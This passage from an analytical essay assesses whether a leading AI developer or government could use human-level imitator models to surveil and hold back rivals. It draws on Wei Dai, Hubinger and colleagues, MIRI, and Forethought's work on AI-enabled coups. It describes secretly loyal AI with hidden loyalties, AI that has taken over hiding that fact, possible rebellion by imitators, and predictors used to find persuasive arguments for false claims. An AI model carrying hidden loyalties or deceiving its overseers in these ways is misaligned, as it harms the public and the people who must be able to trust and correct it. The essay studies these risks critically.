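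But a leading company in 2026 wouldn't need to start so small. In an earlier example, a million copies of a 70-billion-parameter imitator ran on about 35,000 H100 chips, so 700 million copies would need at least 24.5 million chips. At 2025 prices, those would cost about $770 billion. Anthropic has already committed to buy about $895 billion of compute, according to Parekh. But the leader would have to use nearly all of that compute for surveillance and would have little left to sell.

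The leader might also not need to watch everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Watching 50,000 people would take 5,000 imitators, fewer than the example starts with. Many more people could follow a published recipe such as R1's, but watching a million of them would take 100,000 imitators, a number the example reaches in ten months.

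Numbers are therefore probably not the main obstacle. To watch an engineer in Shenzhen, the leader needs a camera in the room or access to the engineer's computer. To stop the engineer, someone has to cut the power or make an arrest. A government can do these things on its own territory, but a company can't lawfully do them anywhere without a government's help. Hacking and trickery would be crimes in most countries where the company used them.

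### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai asked what strategy would overcome other people's defenses with only human-level skills, and doubted that a leader could take control without "triggering a war that you can't necessarily win". Cohen didn't describe a strategy, but guessed that a few dozen people could work out the details in a year. Dai's objection has become harder to answer because governments now treat AI as a matter of national security. A state that found a foreign company's imitators inside its computers would probably consider it an attack by that company's country and might respond with missiles.

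The leader's head start might not last either, because Cohen accepted that a careless rival can pay for its growth from earnings too. If the rival starts with a quarter of the leader's compute but doubles it every two months while the leader doubles every three, it catches up in a year.

Cohen thought real people could stay in charge of 700 million imitators, since whoever decides what an imitator sees has "an arsenal of carrots and sticks". Rewards would take little computing time, the owner could watch everything, and an imitator would have to be very unlike a person to organize a rebellion against everyone's interests. He thought this resembled governing a large population, which people have managed before, more than the usual problems of controlling AI. He admitted that the imitators might have experiences like a prisoner's, but hoped that careful choice of training data would prevent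 this.

Wei Dai replied that nobody has found a very robust way to govern large populations and that running such a system could corrupt the values of the people in charge. He also asked whether imitators that managed other imitators might develop ambitions of their own. Another commenter, shminux, expected a powerful group of imitators to become hostile to real people, arguing that people are reasonably benign only while they have little power over others.

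Cohen called the setup "a dictator's dream" and meant it as a reason to think the leader could keep control. It's also the best reason to worry about the leader, because if the rewards, punishments and flow of information all work as Cohen describes, nobody inside the system can resist an order from the top.

His design has a practical weakness too. In the version that keeps consulting people as it learns, an imitator copies someone who wasn't present for most of the work. Wei Dai compared this to a person with amnesia who relies on notes, and Cohen agreed. That may be good enough for watching a screen, but it would be a handicap in an investigation that lasted months. (Cohen's other version, which stops learning before anyone uses it, avoids consulting people at all.)

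Wei Dai remained skeptical but thought the idea might be worth including among several approaches, since it didn't seem especially bad compared with the others.

### Decisive acts short of policing

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues considered less drastic uses for a lead. They looked for "pivotal acts", things a team with a powerful predictor could do to greatly reduce the danger from AI. The team would have to act quickly, because others would soon have predictors just as good.

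The obvious use of the leader's months of lead time is safety research. Even a model of one researcher could help a great deal if the team used it every day to predict what that person would do when well rested and in a good mood. But a rival would still have to adopt the results.

The team could also ask the predictor what will happen after somebody deploys a particular AGI. Hubinger and colleagues wouldn't trust a reassuring answer, because an AI that had taken over might make the world look fine, and the test would miss any AI able to do that. But they would probably trust a prediction of disaster, which might persuade the AGI's builders to stop.

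The leading team could also try to persuade other developers to slow down, postpone a release or join a single organization. It could test many arguments on the predictor and pick those most likely to work. Predicting only a few days or a week ahead should be less risky than predicting further ahead, though Hubinger and colleagues still consider it quite risky. The method would also find convincing arguments for false claims, so they want the team to make sure a claim is true before promoting it. Rivals who knew how the leader chose its arguments would have good reason to ignore them.

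Finally, the leader could get rich by predicting inventions in unrelated fields, and use the money to "buy off or redirect" people who work on making AI more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $3 million a year would cost $15 billion, less than a fifth of Anthropic's annual revenue, which is running at $81 billion according to Parekh. But the companies would still have their chips and could hire replacements, who would then expect the same offer. An American company also could not hire away China's engineers if the Chinese government objected.

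Each act also makes the next one riskier. The predictor learns about the world partly from news of what people do, and a series of strange, well-timed moves by one company would raise the probability it assigns to a manipulative AI being behind them. It might then start predicting that AI's output. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend a few reasonable-looking acts with broad effects rather than many small ones.

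They also want the leader to keep its models' abilities secret, because rivals are much more likely to achieve something once they know it's possible. But secrecy makes it harder for the leader to convince others that it is too far ahead to challenge, or that what it has seen is frightening.

All of these acts could buy time or win people over, but none would stop a determined government.

### A government as the leader

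A government has police, courts and an army, so it could stop rivals at home and put far more pressure on rivals abroad than a company could. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's research agenda from May 2025, describes a "US National Project" in which the government takes increasingly direct control of American AI development. The government might nationalize the companies, partner with them or back one of them, while blocking AI progress in other countries. It would then race to build AI far smarter than human experts, hoping for a military advantage large enough to control AI everywhere.

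MIRI compares this to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program, which each cost about half a percent of US economic output a year at their peaks. The same share of today's output, roughly $30 trillion, would be about $150 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have together already committed about $1.6 trillion to compute, so a government would mainly contribute legal authority rather than money.

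The agenda lists seven ways the project could fail:

- China overtakes the United States.
- Terrorists or rogue states get hold of dangerous AI.
- Rivals go to war or sabotage the project.
- The chips or the training methods turn out to be inadequate.
- The AI escapes human control.
- The project succeeds technically but doesn't produce a decisive advantage, for instance because other countries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
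- People in charge use the AI to seize power, or the measures needed to keep the world safe prove too invasive for voters to accept.

MIRI also compares the project with three other scenarios. "Light-Touch" is close to the situation today, with private companies racing under little regulation.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
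| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Researchers who favor a halt made these ratings by judgment, without calculating them. But the ratings for the national project follow fairly directly from its design, because it rushes to build the most dangerous kind of AI, frightens other nuclear powers and gives a few people control of the result.

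The imitator plan would need a national project that stopped at human level. The agenda briefly mentions a similar possibility, in which AI systems that could replace human workers might give a country a large economic advantage without any increase in ability, and the country might turn this into stable control. Stopping there would avoid much of the danger of losing control of the AI, but it would also give up much of the power. Millions of AIs doing office work can make a country rich, and probably improve its spying and its weapons, but they are unlikely to find every Russian submarine, so the country would still have to bargain with other nuclear powers, however large its economy.

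The leader could at least bargain from a strong position, offering other countries a share of the gains from its imitators, or trade they couldn't easily replace, in return for inspections. MIRI points out that a project that had combined all American development could also halt more easily, since fewer developers would have to agree. It could then design the technology for enforcing a halt elsewhere.

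### One Western project or several

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought considered this question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the leading projects would end the race among Western companies. On current figures, OpenAI and Anthropic are level with each other and about three months ahead of Moonshot. If the two merged, they could use those months for caution without worrying about each other. If they had equal compute, pooling their chips would also double their compute advantage over any outsider.

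However, a single government-backed project would look much more like a weapons program, and China might respond by speeding up its own work or by attacking early. The effect on security is unclear. A single project would have fewer places to protect and could get help from intelligence agencies, but it would attract more determined spies, and one successful theft would give them everything.

Davidson and Hadshar found the overall balance very uncertain but tentatively opposed merging projects because it would concentrate too much power. With several projects, customers and officials can go elsewhere if one behaves badly, and each company has an interest in exposing the others' misconduct.

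The case for merging AI companies is somewhat stronger than usual under a plan based on imitators, because the main danger is that one company builds stronger AI while the others hold back. But a law that sets the same capability limit for every company would also address that danger, and it would leave several companies in existence. Merging is better only if inspectors can't enforce such a law.

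### Whether a careful leader stays careful

A leader would have to stay careful for years, even if the people who promised restraint left or changed their minds. If it had a 90% chance of staying careful each year, it would have a 59% chance of staying careful for five years and a 35% chance of doing so for ten.

Anthropic has tried to protect its founders' intentions from its investors. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), after the company filed to go public on October 26. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. Through a holding company, the seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing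 that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

The founders' voting control should help a leader that wants to wait, because shareholders who would prefer faster growth can't outvote them. But it doesn't oblige the founders to be careful, and shareholders who became alarmed about safety couldn't outvote them either. The trust is the main internal check, since it could elect directors willing to replace the chief executive. How effective that check is depends on whether the trustees are willing to overrule the founders in a crisis, and on how hard it is to amend the trustees' powers.

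Anthropic's compute commitments are also about 11 times its current annualized revenue, so it has to grow a great deal to meet them. A company in that position would find it very hard to stop at human-level AI, whoever controlled its voting rights.

Amodei doesn't claim that Anthropic could hold everyone back by itself. He says his "race to the top" is not a rush to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He also admits that although a company sets a stronger example when it leads, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals work harder to catch a leader, and they learn from its products what is possible. A careful company that took the lead to slow everyone down later might therefore shorten the time available, and would have to make up the lost time before it did any good.

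In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people followed his advice, the companies would lose skilled researchers and perhaps some of their reputation. They would also lose the employees most likely to object to a reckless decision or report a secret training run. Whether leaving helps depends on whether those employees can still change what their company does, because if they can't, their work mainly helps it race.

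Employees have influence only while the company needs them. Once imitators do most of the research, the company can replace employees who resign, and others might not notice.

### Power over everyone else

A leader able to hold back every rival would have more power than any government has ever had. That power would be harmful even if it prevented a catastrophe, because everyone else would be subject to the leader's will and might have no way to remove the leader.

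Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examined the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Even dictators have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to carry out their orders, and many attempts to seize power have failed because these people refused. AI that can do their work removes this obstacle. The paper describes three ways a small group could exploit it:

- **Open loyalty.** Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them.
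- **Secret loyalty.** Developers build in a hidden loyalty to themselves, which persists when the army or government starts using the system.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people at a leading project get sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Human-level imitators seem less dangerous in the third respect, since no single copy is better than an able person. They might also inherit some human scruples, but their owner could get around those, as it could with copies of scientists doing secret research. The owner could imitate only people who always obey, or tell a copy of a decent police officer that a peaceful crowd is armed. The policing plan combines exclusive access with a workforce that answers to one employer, so it comes close to providing what such a coup would need.

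How much risk of a leader abusing its power people should accept depends on the alternative. In the earlier two-party example, sharing a world under restraint was worth 70 and living under a rival's success was worth 20. If a leader could hold everyone back without a war but would abuse its power with probability *q*, this outcome would be worth 70 − 50*q* to everyone else. An open race was worth 54 when the chance of disaster was 10%, and 30 when it was 50%. Other people should therefore prefer the leader to a race if they put the chance of abuse below 32% in the first case or below 80% in the second. If they think lasting tyranny would be as bad as a disaster, these limits fall to 23% and 57%.

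So someone who is sure a race would end in catastrophe could reasonably accept a fairly untrustworthy leader. Anyone who wants power can misuse this argument by exaggerating the danger of a race. The leader is also the worst judge of *q*, because most people who have abused power probably began by thinking they wouldn't.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards that reduce *q*. They say developers should train AI to refuse to help with a coup, even when the head of the company or the government orders it. Outsiders should audit the AI for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies should have access to the most capable systems. Under these safeguards, a leader that uses imitators as police would have to let courts, legislators and perhaps foreign governments see what the imitators do and overrule them. The leader could then no longer act alone, and would need much the same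 cooperation from other countries as a treaty does.
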